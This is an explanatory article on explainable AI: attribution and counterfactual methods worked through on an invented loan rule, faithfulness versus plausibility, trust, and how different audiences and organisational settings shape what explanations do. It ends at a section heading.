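# Explanations of AI Systems: Whom They Serve and What They Can Hide

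## What counts as an explanation of an AI system?

An explanation of an AI system is information for a person about how the system behaves in general or why it produced a particular output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a paragraph of advice. Engineers, doctors, regulators and the people affected by a decision want different things from explanations. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) try to provide them.

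Explaining a program used to be fairly easy. MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written, so it could explain a diagnosis to a doctor by listing the rules behind it. Most systems now use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (the part of the system that turns inputs into an output) until the outputs fit many past examples. Nobody writes whatever rules the model ends up following, so the system has no such list to give.

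### Why many models are hard to follow

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, looked at systems that classify and rank, from spam filters to credit scoring, and identified three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A lender, for example, may fear that competitors will copy its scoring rule or that applicants will game it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not read the formula even if it were public. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it works, which make a system opaque even to experts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a modern model can hold millions of interdependent variables, and that conveying this to a layperson is extremely hard.

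Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Publishing a model ends secrecy but doesn't address the other kinds. A short course in statistics would let a loan applicant read a two-line formula, but it wouldn't help with a neural network. So when a lender calls its model a black box, it matters which kind of opacity the lender means, because a secret two-line formula is opaque only because the lender chooses to keep it secret.

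### Simple models and after-the-fact accounts

Builders can respond to complexity in two broad ways. They can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a trained person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score. Or they can keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterward by a separate method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grant that a simple model is its own best explanation, but they argue for post-hoc methods because the most accurate models on large datasets are often complex.

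Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties. One is simulatability, which means a person can work through every step from inputs to output in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means each input and each number in the model has a meaning of its own. A linear model (a weighted sum of inputs) with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be easier to take in than a very deep decision tree. Decomposability is also fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

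Researchers still disagree about how much builders should give up for simplicity. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has called for an end to post-hoc methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong", a position that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat as the most prominent in the debate. Lipton has the opposite worry, that a hospital that insists on transparent models to win over its doctors may end up with worse care. Even with a simple model, any explanation that a person can use leaves something out. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that a complete account of a decision would include the whole model and all its training data, which no one could absorb.

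### A loan refusal, worked through

Take an invented lender with a very plain scoring rule, where income is in thousands of euros:

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 8 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 36 and two missed payments scores 36 − 16 = 20, so the lender refuses the loan.

This rule is an interpretable model. Printing it would give the applicant a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. The applicant may care more about a local explanation, which covers a single output, such as this refusal. With a real lender's model, a local post-hoc explanation may be all that anyone can offer. The toy rule's advantage is that a reader can check every answer by hand.

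One kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It starts from a comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 36. The refused applicant scores 16 points less, and SHAP divides those 16 points between the two inputs. To do so it swaps the applicant's own facts in, a few at a time:

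| Facts taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the average applicant) | 36 |
| Income only | 32 |
| Missed payments only | 24 |
| Both | 20 |

Putting the income in first moves the score from 36 to 32, and putting it in last moves the score from 24 to 20, so income accounts for −4 either way. Missed payments account for −12 in both orders. The two numbers sum to −16, which is the whole gap. For a linear rule, multiplying each weight by the input's distance from the average gives the same numbers directly, with 1 × (36 − 40) = −4 for income and −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12 for missed payments.

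The point of trying both orders only shows when inputs interact. Suppose the lender takes off six further points from anyone who combines an income under 38 with more than one missed payment. The applicant now scores 14. Income costs 4 points if it goes in first and 10 if it goes in last, because by then the missed payments are already there to trigger the penalty. SHAP averages the two and reports −7 for income, and by the same reasoning −15 for missed payments. Each input gets half of the penalty. (This fills the gaps with one average applicant. The usual version averages the score over many applicants' values, which for the original rule comes to the same thing.)

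In general, SHAP takes an input, goes through every possible set of the other inputs, and works out how much the average output changes when the input joins that set. It then averages those changes, weighting each set by the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before the one in question. In symbols, the attribution for input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr]$$

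Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $J$ is a set of inputs that does not contain $j$, $|J|$ is its size, and $v(J)$ is the average output when the inputs in $J$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do across the population. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so the sum is the plain average above. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

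The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, it is the only one with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input has a share of zero, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. These properties are a reason to prefer SHAP to its rivals, but they don't determine whom to compare the applicant with. If the same applicant is compared with someone who only just passes, with an income of 38 and one missed payment, the shares become −2 and −8.

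### What would have changed the answer

The applicant may care less about each input's share in the decision than about how to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed it for automated decisions, with the example of a person who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Producing one requires only a search for a nearby set of inputs that gets a different answer, without any account of how the model works inside.

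For the invented applicant, an income of 46 would flip the decision (46 − 16 = 30), and so would having no missed payments (36 − 0 = 36). Having one missed payment would not, since that gives 28, but one missed payment and an income of 38 would. All of these counterfactuals are true. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world", the smallest change that flips the decision. But finding the smallest change means deciding how many thousand euros equal one missed payment, which the model does not determine. They also doubt that the closest change is always the most helpful. A person can hope to earn more next year but cannot undo last year's missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering what the person can change.

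Both explanations are faithful to the same eight-word rule, but each leaves something out. The applicant can tell from −4 and −12 that missed payments account for most of the shortfall from the average, but not that the pass mark is 30. "An income of 46" gives the applicant an exact target but no information about missed payments.

### LIME, anchors and written reasons

LIME, the other widely used attribution method, is designed to work on any model without looking inside it (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance an email with some of the words removed, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. On the loan rule, a fit in the original units would recover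 the rule's own weights, 1 and −8. On a complicated model, the explanation holds only near the case in question, and an input that matters a great deal there may hardly matter elsewhere.

LIME does not make clear how near another case must be for its explanation to apply. *Anchors* (2018), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem. An anchor is an if-then rule that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For example, their model almost always rates a film review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad". They required a rule to hold in at least 95% of the cases that meet its conditions (its precision), and among such rules they preferred the one that applies to the most cases (its coverage). For the refused applicant, "two or more missed payments and an income under 46" is an anchor with no exceptions. "Two or more missed payments" alone covers more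 people, and it also qualifies if at least 95% of them fall short of the pass mark. In a model of 400 decision trees for predicting bad loans, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

A system can also give its reasons in sentences. In older designs, a separate model wrote them. Lipton describes a research project in which a program learned to choose moves in a game and a second model learned to produce the kind of commentary human players had given. Today's language models write their own, either after the answer or before it in a reasoning trace. Sentences are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the way a model produces them does not guarantee that they match whatever produced the answer.

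### Faithful and merely convincing

The standard terms for that worry are faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which it sounds convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If the invented lender wrote that it refused the applicant because of their short time at their current address, the letter would be plausible but false, since the rule does not use addresses.

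Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible case, because the judge acts on it.

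Asking people whether an explanation is good measures plausibility only. If they could tell that it was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and reject even improved performance as evidence. They imagine a tool that highlights words in a text at random, picking meaningful words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool than without it, and the highlighting would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. (It would be a useful tool! It just would not be a faithful explanation.)

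A better test of an explanation is to act on it. If it identifies certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output. Such tests rest on assumptions, for example that each word contributes independently of the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. They hold interpretable models to the same standard. Researchers used to treat attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

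### Trust and trustworthiness

Developers often justify explanations as a way to build trust, but the word is used both for a person's attitude towards a system and for trustworthiness, the property of the system that justifies that attitude. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, stress that people often trust a model that does not deserve it, and that someone will refuse to use even the best model. A person's expertise, personality and culture also affect their trust, even when the system stays the same.

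In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged the outputs of a skin lesion classifier and could hardly separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy. A survey that asks users how trustworthy a system is may therefore mostly record how they feel about it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) adds that trust always concerns something in particular, which it calls a contract. A loan officer trusts a credit model to identify people who will repay. An applicant who trusts the model trusts it not to turn down a loan they deserve. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. The paper also shows how an explanation can give grounds for trust without improving the model. For example, a classifier might be right only half the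 time, no better than a coin flip, but be more reliable for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals this lets the user know when to rely on it.

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. More trust helps people accept correct outputs but doesn't help them reject wrong ones. Peters and Visser argue that people must be able to find reasons not to rely on a system if they are to avoid overreliance, and they want researchers to measure healthy distrust alongside trust.

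### What people hope explanations will do

Of the hoped-for uses of explanations, debugging has the clearest early success. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a problem that a classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

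The same kind of discovery can matter for safety. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. The *Anchors* paper gives an example about fairness. In a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one rule that almost always determined the prediction included being male and black among its conditions.

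Another hope is that explanations give people agency, letting them act on decisions about themselves. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the decision subject, the person the system decides about: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for next time. The last two differ, because working towards a higher income after a refusal means accepting the decision rather than arguing that it was wrong. A further aim is acceptance. Ribeiro and colleagues open by saying that people will not use a model they do not trust, and cite earlier findings that explanations made users more willing to accept film recommendations.

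Lipton's main point is that these are different goals, that the word "interpretability" had been used for all of them, and that some of them conflict. The newsgroup explanation helped with debugging because it gave people a reason to reject the classifier, but for the same reason it would have failed a provider (the organisation that supplies the explanation) that wanted people to accept it. Lipton warns that builders who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to name its goal and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

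## Who asks for explanations, and what does each need?

An applicant, a loan officer and a regulator can all ask why a lender refused a loan, but the same answer will not suit all of them. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify the people who need explanations, and a designer who relies on only one classification will miss some of those people's needs.

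### Roles, wants and knowledge

Tomsett and colleagues sort people by their role around a system. Creators own or build the system. Operators enter the inputs and receive the outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision subjects are affected by the decisions, data subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. A person's job title doesn't reliably show their role. In the paper's loan scenario, the employee who talks to the applicant is only an operator, because senior staff have already set the decision logic. In the medical scenario, the researchers debated who the executor was, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient accepts or declines it.

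Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what people want from a system and treat explanations as a means of satisfying those wants. They group people into classes, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They also distinguish having a good system from knowing that it is good. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this distinction to a construction manager who has a tool for assessing safety risks. The manager needs the tool to be reliable and needs to be able to tell that it is.

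Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, describe what people know separately from what they want. They object to sorting people by role or ranking them from novice to expert. Some role schemes, for example, class both a doctor and a patient as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they need different explanations. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject area of the data, or the surrounding society. The paper divides needs into three levels, with two long-term goals (understanding and trust) at the top, then seven objectives, such as debugging a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision, and then five tasks that serve the objectives. One task, judging whether a prediction is reliable, helps a doctor decide whether to act on it and helps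 a patient show that it was wrong.

The frameworks differ on who can find a fault in a model. Role-based schemes assign debugging to the system's creators. For Suresh and colleagues, anyone might do it, because an applicant may know that a "missed payment" was the bank's own error, which no engineer could see in the data. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, still rate patients and customers "low" on both technical and domain knowledge, which is probably fair for statistics and medicine but leaves out what people know about themselves. Roles do have a practical advantage, though, because a bank can list its loan officers and auditors much more easily than it can plan for nine kinds of knowledge and fourteen needs.

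### What each audience asks

Developers want to know where a model fails and what would fix it. They know machine learning well and the subject area less well, and they can change the model directly. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that analysed videos of drivers' faces and used heat maps to show which parts of an image most affected the output. A model meant to detect raised cheeks turned out to focus on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could read the heat maps for one video, but they found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. This seriously limits the heat maps' usefulness to developers, who usually need to see patterns across many cases.

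Developers can also use accounts of a model's internals, which are of little use to anyone else. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a high-school student who uses ChatGPT for homework. They would judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning whether its reader can do something with it.

A loan officer or a doctor must decide whether to accept the system's output in a single case. They can override the system, look for more evidence or justify the decision to the person affected. They need a local explanation in the terms of the field they know. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), explaining a declined credit application this way means tying the poor score to things an analyst can find in the record, such as recent payment problems or heavy use of available credit.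 A heat map often doesn't provide this kind of explanation. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* describes a pneumonia case in which the highlighted area covered much of one part of a lung, and the doctor could not tell whether the model had detected a medical sign or a quirk of the scan.

Professionals also need to know when a tool tends to go wrong, which they can rarely learn from an explanation of one output. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors consistently asked about a proposed tool's specific limitations. Some of the most useful information may come from outside the model. In an example from Ehsan and Riedl, a software salesman sees the main factors behind an AI tool's recommended price, quotes that price, and loses the client. He might have hesitated if the screen had also shown that more than 65% of his colleagues had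 rejected the tool's recommendation.

Decision subjects want to know why they got their result and what they can do about it. Few could read the model, but they can often check the facts that went into it better than the provider can. So they need those facts in plain words, and a counterfactual they could act on. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for decision subjects, professionals and auditors, but SHAP and LIME only for developers and auditors.

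Managers have to decide whether to use a system at all. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes organisations that want explanations in order to check their engineers' work, meet legal requirements and gain their users' trust, but lack the knowledge to fix the model themselves. A short global summary suits managers best, covering how often the model is wrong, for which customers, and at what cost. Managers also care how other people respond to explanations. Suresh and colleagues found papers that listed persuading the user as a goal, but left it out of their framework because the deploying company imposed that need on the user. Persuasion still matters for predicting which explanations a company will choose.

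Auditors and regulators care more about a system's refusals as a whole than about any single one. According to *TRACE* (2026), an auditor will ask what share of a system's decisions the company can currently explain to the required standard, whether that share is rising or falling, and whether it includes the riskiest decisions, such as loan denials. SHAP and LIME don't provide this information. Auditors may also need to investigate old decisions. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this requires the explanation the system gave at the time, and a system that still responds to "what if" tests as it did then. Meeting these requirements could be very expensive for a model that keeps learning from new data.

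The wider public asks whether an organisation should be using such a system, and who loses if it does. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE treats the public and bystanders as a separate audience. People can answer the public's questions without technical training if they know the rule and its effects. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman describes how students in England protested in cities around the country because they had learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools.

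Some members of the public are also data subjects. A past borrower who asks a lender to delete their record may want to know whether this will change the model. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it depends on the type of model. One that compares each applicant directly with stored records changes at once, while a neural network stays the same until someone retrains it.

### One refusal, six explanations

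The invented lender from the previous section approves applicants who score 30 or more, and the applicant scored 20. Here is what each audience might need to read about that refusal. The figures about other customers are also invented.

| Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Developer | Score 20. Compared with the average applicant, income contributed −4 and missed payments −12. Missed payments were the larger factor in 70% of this month's refusals. Eleven applicants' records list the same missed payment twice. |
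| Loan officer | Score 20, pass mark 30. Two missed payments took off 16 points. The score takes no account of why the applicant missed them, or of any pay rise since the application. Check both before confirming the refusal. |
| Applicant | We refused your loan because your income is €36,000 and our records show two missed payments, in March and April. With the same payment record, an income of €46,000 would have been enough. If you did not miss these payments, please tell us, because without them we would have approved the loan. |
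| Manager | The rule refuses 35% of applicants. Of the borrowers it approved last year, 3% have fallen behind. |
| Auditor | The full formula with the date of every change, refusal rates by sex and age group, the results of tests with slightly altered inputs, and a stored copy of the letter to this applicant. |
| Public | We score applicants on income and missed payments and on nothing else. We refuse about a third of them, and more of those on low incomes. |

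None of these explanations could replace the others. The applicant's letter covers a single case, so a developer could read it without discovering the duplicate records. The public statement is accurate but gives the applicant nothing to check or aim for, and most of the auditor's file is about other people.

The duplicates also show why the texts have to fit together. Suppose the applicant is one of the eleven and really missed only one payment. The corrected score of 28 still leads to a refusal, but the letter was wrong, and an income of 38 would now be enough instead of 46. The developer could find the error in the records, and the applicant could find it by remembering what happened in April, if the letter mentions April.

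### Who received explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues studied how organisations were using explanations in 2019 and found that the usual reader was an engineer. They interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations had deployed them. Feature attribution was the most common method, and no interviewee reported deploying a global method. Of the eight uses in the paper's table, five served machine learning engineers, three served other professionals (loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the people affected. A system for Medicare applications produced counterfactual explanations, which an applicant could readily use, but these also went to engineers.

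The organisations often wanted to do more. One firm that explained credit models to banks hoped to show borrowers the attributions eventually. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Other interviewees worried that explanations would leak private data, or found that the explanations conflicted with their experts' judgment, partly because the models had learned accidental patterns. That last reason for withholding explanations deserves some suspicion, because an attribution that shows a model relying on an accidental pattern may have revealed a fault in the model, and the customer bears the consequences.

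These interviews are now old, and most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they were hardly typical. In a more recent survey, in *Position* (2026), 34 researchers and practitioners answered questions about a project in which they had used explanations. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. The survey is small and covers aims, whereas the 2019 study covered who read the explanations, so it can't show whether the balance has shifted. But it suggests debugging is still one of the main uses.

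Good intentions may not be enough to change this. In an experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to write explanations for the end users of an image classifier. To explain the model as a whole, more than half gave technical statistics such as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that few users will have heard of. To explain individual results, 98% marked the important parts of the image, often without guidance on how to read the marks. They mostly used tools from standard software libraries. The developers wrote the kind of explanation they would have wanted themselves, without trying to hide anything.

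### How AI training changes the reading

Developers who test an explanation on their colleagues may learn little about how customers will take it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people, recruited online, who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Everyone imagined being stranded on another planet, and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. They differed only in how they explained themselves:

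- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary sentences.
- Another only announced each move, as in "I will move right".
- The last displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the system's estimates of how good each possible move was.

Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance.

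Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers. People without AI training had about twice the AI students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the AI students had 2.15 times the other group's odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. People without AI training were also less enthusiastic about reasons, which they clearly preferred to bare announcements only on friendliness.

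The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they judged the numerical robot to be more intelligent. Many assumed the numbers came from an algorithm they could use to debug the robot if it failed, but the numbers could show only which move the system rated highest, not why. Some people in the other group were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." These participants liked the bare announcements for confirming that the robot was doing what it said.

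The study measured impressions of an imaginary mission, and students are not working engineers. It also can't show that the numbers would lead anyone to make worse decisions. But it is evidence against the idea that technical training protects people from reading too much into an explanation (a later section covers how data scientists misread the standard tools). The rankings also don't show which explanations were faithful. The winning robot's sentences came from a method designed to produce plausible reasons, like those a person might give for the same moves, while the unpopular numbers came directly from the system that chose the moves.

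### Where the needs conflict

Some conflicts are about what explanations are for. Newman's Brookings essay compares the goals in three documents. For engineering, it uses an IEEE survey, where the goals are to justify results, control the system, improve it and discover new knowledge. For deployment, it uses an overview of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, where the goal is for people to learn the system's reasons, its strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future, so that they can work with it. For governance, it uses a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, where the goals are confidence in the system, protection against bias, compliance with rules, and some agency for the people it affects.

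All of these groups want assurance that the system works, but engineers expect to keep changing it, while users and regulators need it to be stable enough to predict or inspect. If an explanation helps an engineer find and fix a fault, an auditor who arrives later may find a model that no longer matches the refusal letters sent before the fix.

Explanations can also conflict with secrecy. The auditor in the loan example needs the full formula, which the lender may regard as a trade secret. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role its own level of access. The fear of gaming is also reasonable, since an honest applicant can use a target of €46,000 to plan, but a dishonest one can simply claim to meet it. But the system's owner decides who sees what, and often has the most to lose from a revealing explanation. Other people's privacy also limits what an explanation can include. The applicant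 would easily understand a few examples of similar past borrowers who got loans, but these could expose the borrowers' finances.

Even when nothing is secret, detail that helps one reader can confuse another. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows that, in credit data, changing the comparison group can change which factor an attribution ranks first. An auditor would want to see the results for several groups, to check that the lender had not picked a convenient one. An applicant who received all of these results would have no way to tell which to act on.

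Separate texts for each role would ease much of this, but readers do not stay in one role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took on the viewpoints of other roles at different times. For example, an applicant who takes a refusal letter to a lawyer is now asking an auditor's questions, and the lawyer will want the formula to check whether the letter matches it.

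## How does the setting change what an explanation does?

Even an accurate explanation that its reader understands can be useful in one setting and useless in another. If a counterfactual explanation tells a refused borrower what higher income would have got the loan approved, the borrower can aim for that income. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues gave the same kind of explanation to eight sitting US judges, along with recommendations from a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges is a very small sample, but their objection makes sense, because knowing that someone with one conviction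 fewer would have got a better score doesn't help a judge decide whether to release this defendant.

### Why this and not that?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to understand the judges' reaction. He surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil and which they often leave unsaid.

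The invented lender from the earlier sections shows how much the foil matters. The lender refused an applicant with an income of €36,000 and two missed payments. If the applicant is thinking of a sister who earns the same, has never missed a payment, and got her loan, the whole answer is "the missed payments". If the applicant is thinking of last year, when the same lender approved them with the same two missed payments and an income of €46,000, the whole answer is "your income fell". Both answers are correct, but neither would satisfy someone asking the other question, and a lender sending a standard refusal letter has to guess which one the applicant means.

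Contrast also makes the explainer's work easier. Miller and colleagues, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton, point out in *Explainable AI* (2017) that the explainer only needs to know what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome. The lender could answer the question about the sister without mentioning income or the pass mark.

People also rarely expect a complete list of causes. They usually pick one or two, with certain biases. So most people wouldn't call a list of 30 feature attributions an explanation, and somebody has to shorten it (a later section covers how a provider can use the choice of what to keep). Miller reports that people find a statistical pattern unsatisfying unless the explainer also gives a cause for it. An applicant who reads that people with two missed payments often fall behind may still ask what that has to do with them.

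This is a problem for machine learning, since the patterns a model uses need not be causes of anything outside the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" Feature attributions can only answer the first question, but someone used to human explanations will easily mistake that for an answer to the second. According to the paper, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart.

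Miller's last main finding is that explanations are social. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation or some other interaction, and adapts it to what they think the listener already believes. A loan officer across the desk can see that the applicant knows about the missed payment in March but looks puzzled about the one in April, which isn't possible by letter. Most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to each other, so it doesn't prove that people want the same from machines. But he cites an argument that they will, because they attribute human traits to artificial agents.

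### Time, authority and blame

Ehsan and Riedl point out that most AI systems with serious consequences operate inside organisations, where groups of people work with them. Suppose officers at two branches of the invented lender see the same screen, with income at −4 and missed payments at −12. At one branch, an officer has half an hour per case and can overrule the system, so the −12 is a reason to phone the applicant and ask about those payments. At the other, an officer has four minutes and needs a manager's signature to overrule the system, so the officer mostly uses the −12 to fill in the reason on the refusal letter.

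The risk of blame also gives a loan officer good reason to follow the system, even when its explanation looks doubtful. If the officer approves a loan against the system's advice and the borrower defaults, the file shows who overruled the system. If the officer wrongly confirms a refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the lender never learns that the applicant would have repaid.

In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about when people choose to consult AI tools. The choice depended on the decision-maker's background, their perceptions of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and what they thought it would mean for others. A better explanation of the model can change those perceptions, but it does little to change the consequences for someone who gets the decision wrong.

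Time pressure is common even where the stakes are high. In Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*, the law professor Brian Barry describes judges in lower courts who must decide cases very quickly and so rely too much on instinct. He suggests that AI could act as a devil's advocate and test a decision before the judge hands it down. But a judge this rushed will also have little time to study an explanation of the AI's objections.

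### Showing what colleagues did

If the organisation affects how people use an AI system's output, an explanation could include information about the organisation. In 2021, Ehsan and others proposed attaching to the output a record of who did what with it, when, and why, which they called social transparency. The previous section's example of the software salesman, who might have hesitated had he known how many colleagues rejected the tool's price, comes from this work. Ehsan and Riedl stress that social transparency requires no change to the model and works even if the model is a black box.

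In the loan office, a record might read: "Senior officer, 4 May, overruled the refusal because the April payment failed when the bank's own system went down." The next officer who sees a missed payment in April will know about the outage, which no feature attribution could show because it isn't among the model's inputs.

Such records also have weaknesses. They show what colleagues did, which may have been wrong, and a new employee may copy the majority. Adding how each case turned out would help, but the lender can see that only for the loans it made. Managers can also use the records to see who overrules the system and how often. Officers who know this may overrule it less, or write reasons meant to protect themselves.

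People outside the organisation want something similar. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) uses the term "social transparency" for information about the decisions a process has made for other people. Participants rated a decision process higher on all four measured aspects of trust when its description included this information, though the effects were small.

An on-screen explanation can't provide some of what people need. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) examines systems that show a company's employees how their colleagues connect to different areas of knowledge. An employee can learn where such a connection came from and still not know whether a manager may use it in a promotion decision. That depends on the company's norms, and the paper recommends clear guidelines, policies against misuse, and a way for employees to raise concerns.

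### The sociotechnical gap

Mark Ackerman, a computer scientist, wrote in 2000 about the gap between what people need from software in social settings and what software can technically do. Researchers now call it the sociotechnical gap, and Ehsan and colleagues applied the idea to explanations in 2023. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, use it to make sense of a confusing body of experiments. In some studies explanations helped less than researchers had hoped, in others they had no effect, and in some they made things worse. Sokol and Vogt think a main reason is that researchers often ignore the context. Small differences in the set-up can change the result, and tests with real experts doing their real work can come out very differently from simplified ones. (The next section covers the experiments on decision quality.)

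One proposal is to test the parts of an explanation separately. A computer can largely check whether an algorithm calculates its attributions correctly, without involving any users. To learn whether a chart of those attributions helps a nurse on a night shift, researchers have to test it with nurses on night shifts. The complete system then needs its own test, because parts that work well separately can still work badly together. This approach seems sensible, but it costs more than showing a chart to a few hundred people online, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

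### Sepsis Watch at Duke

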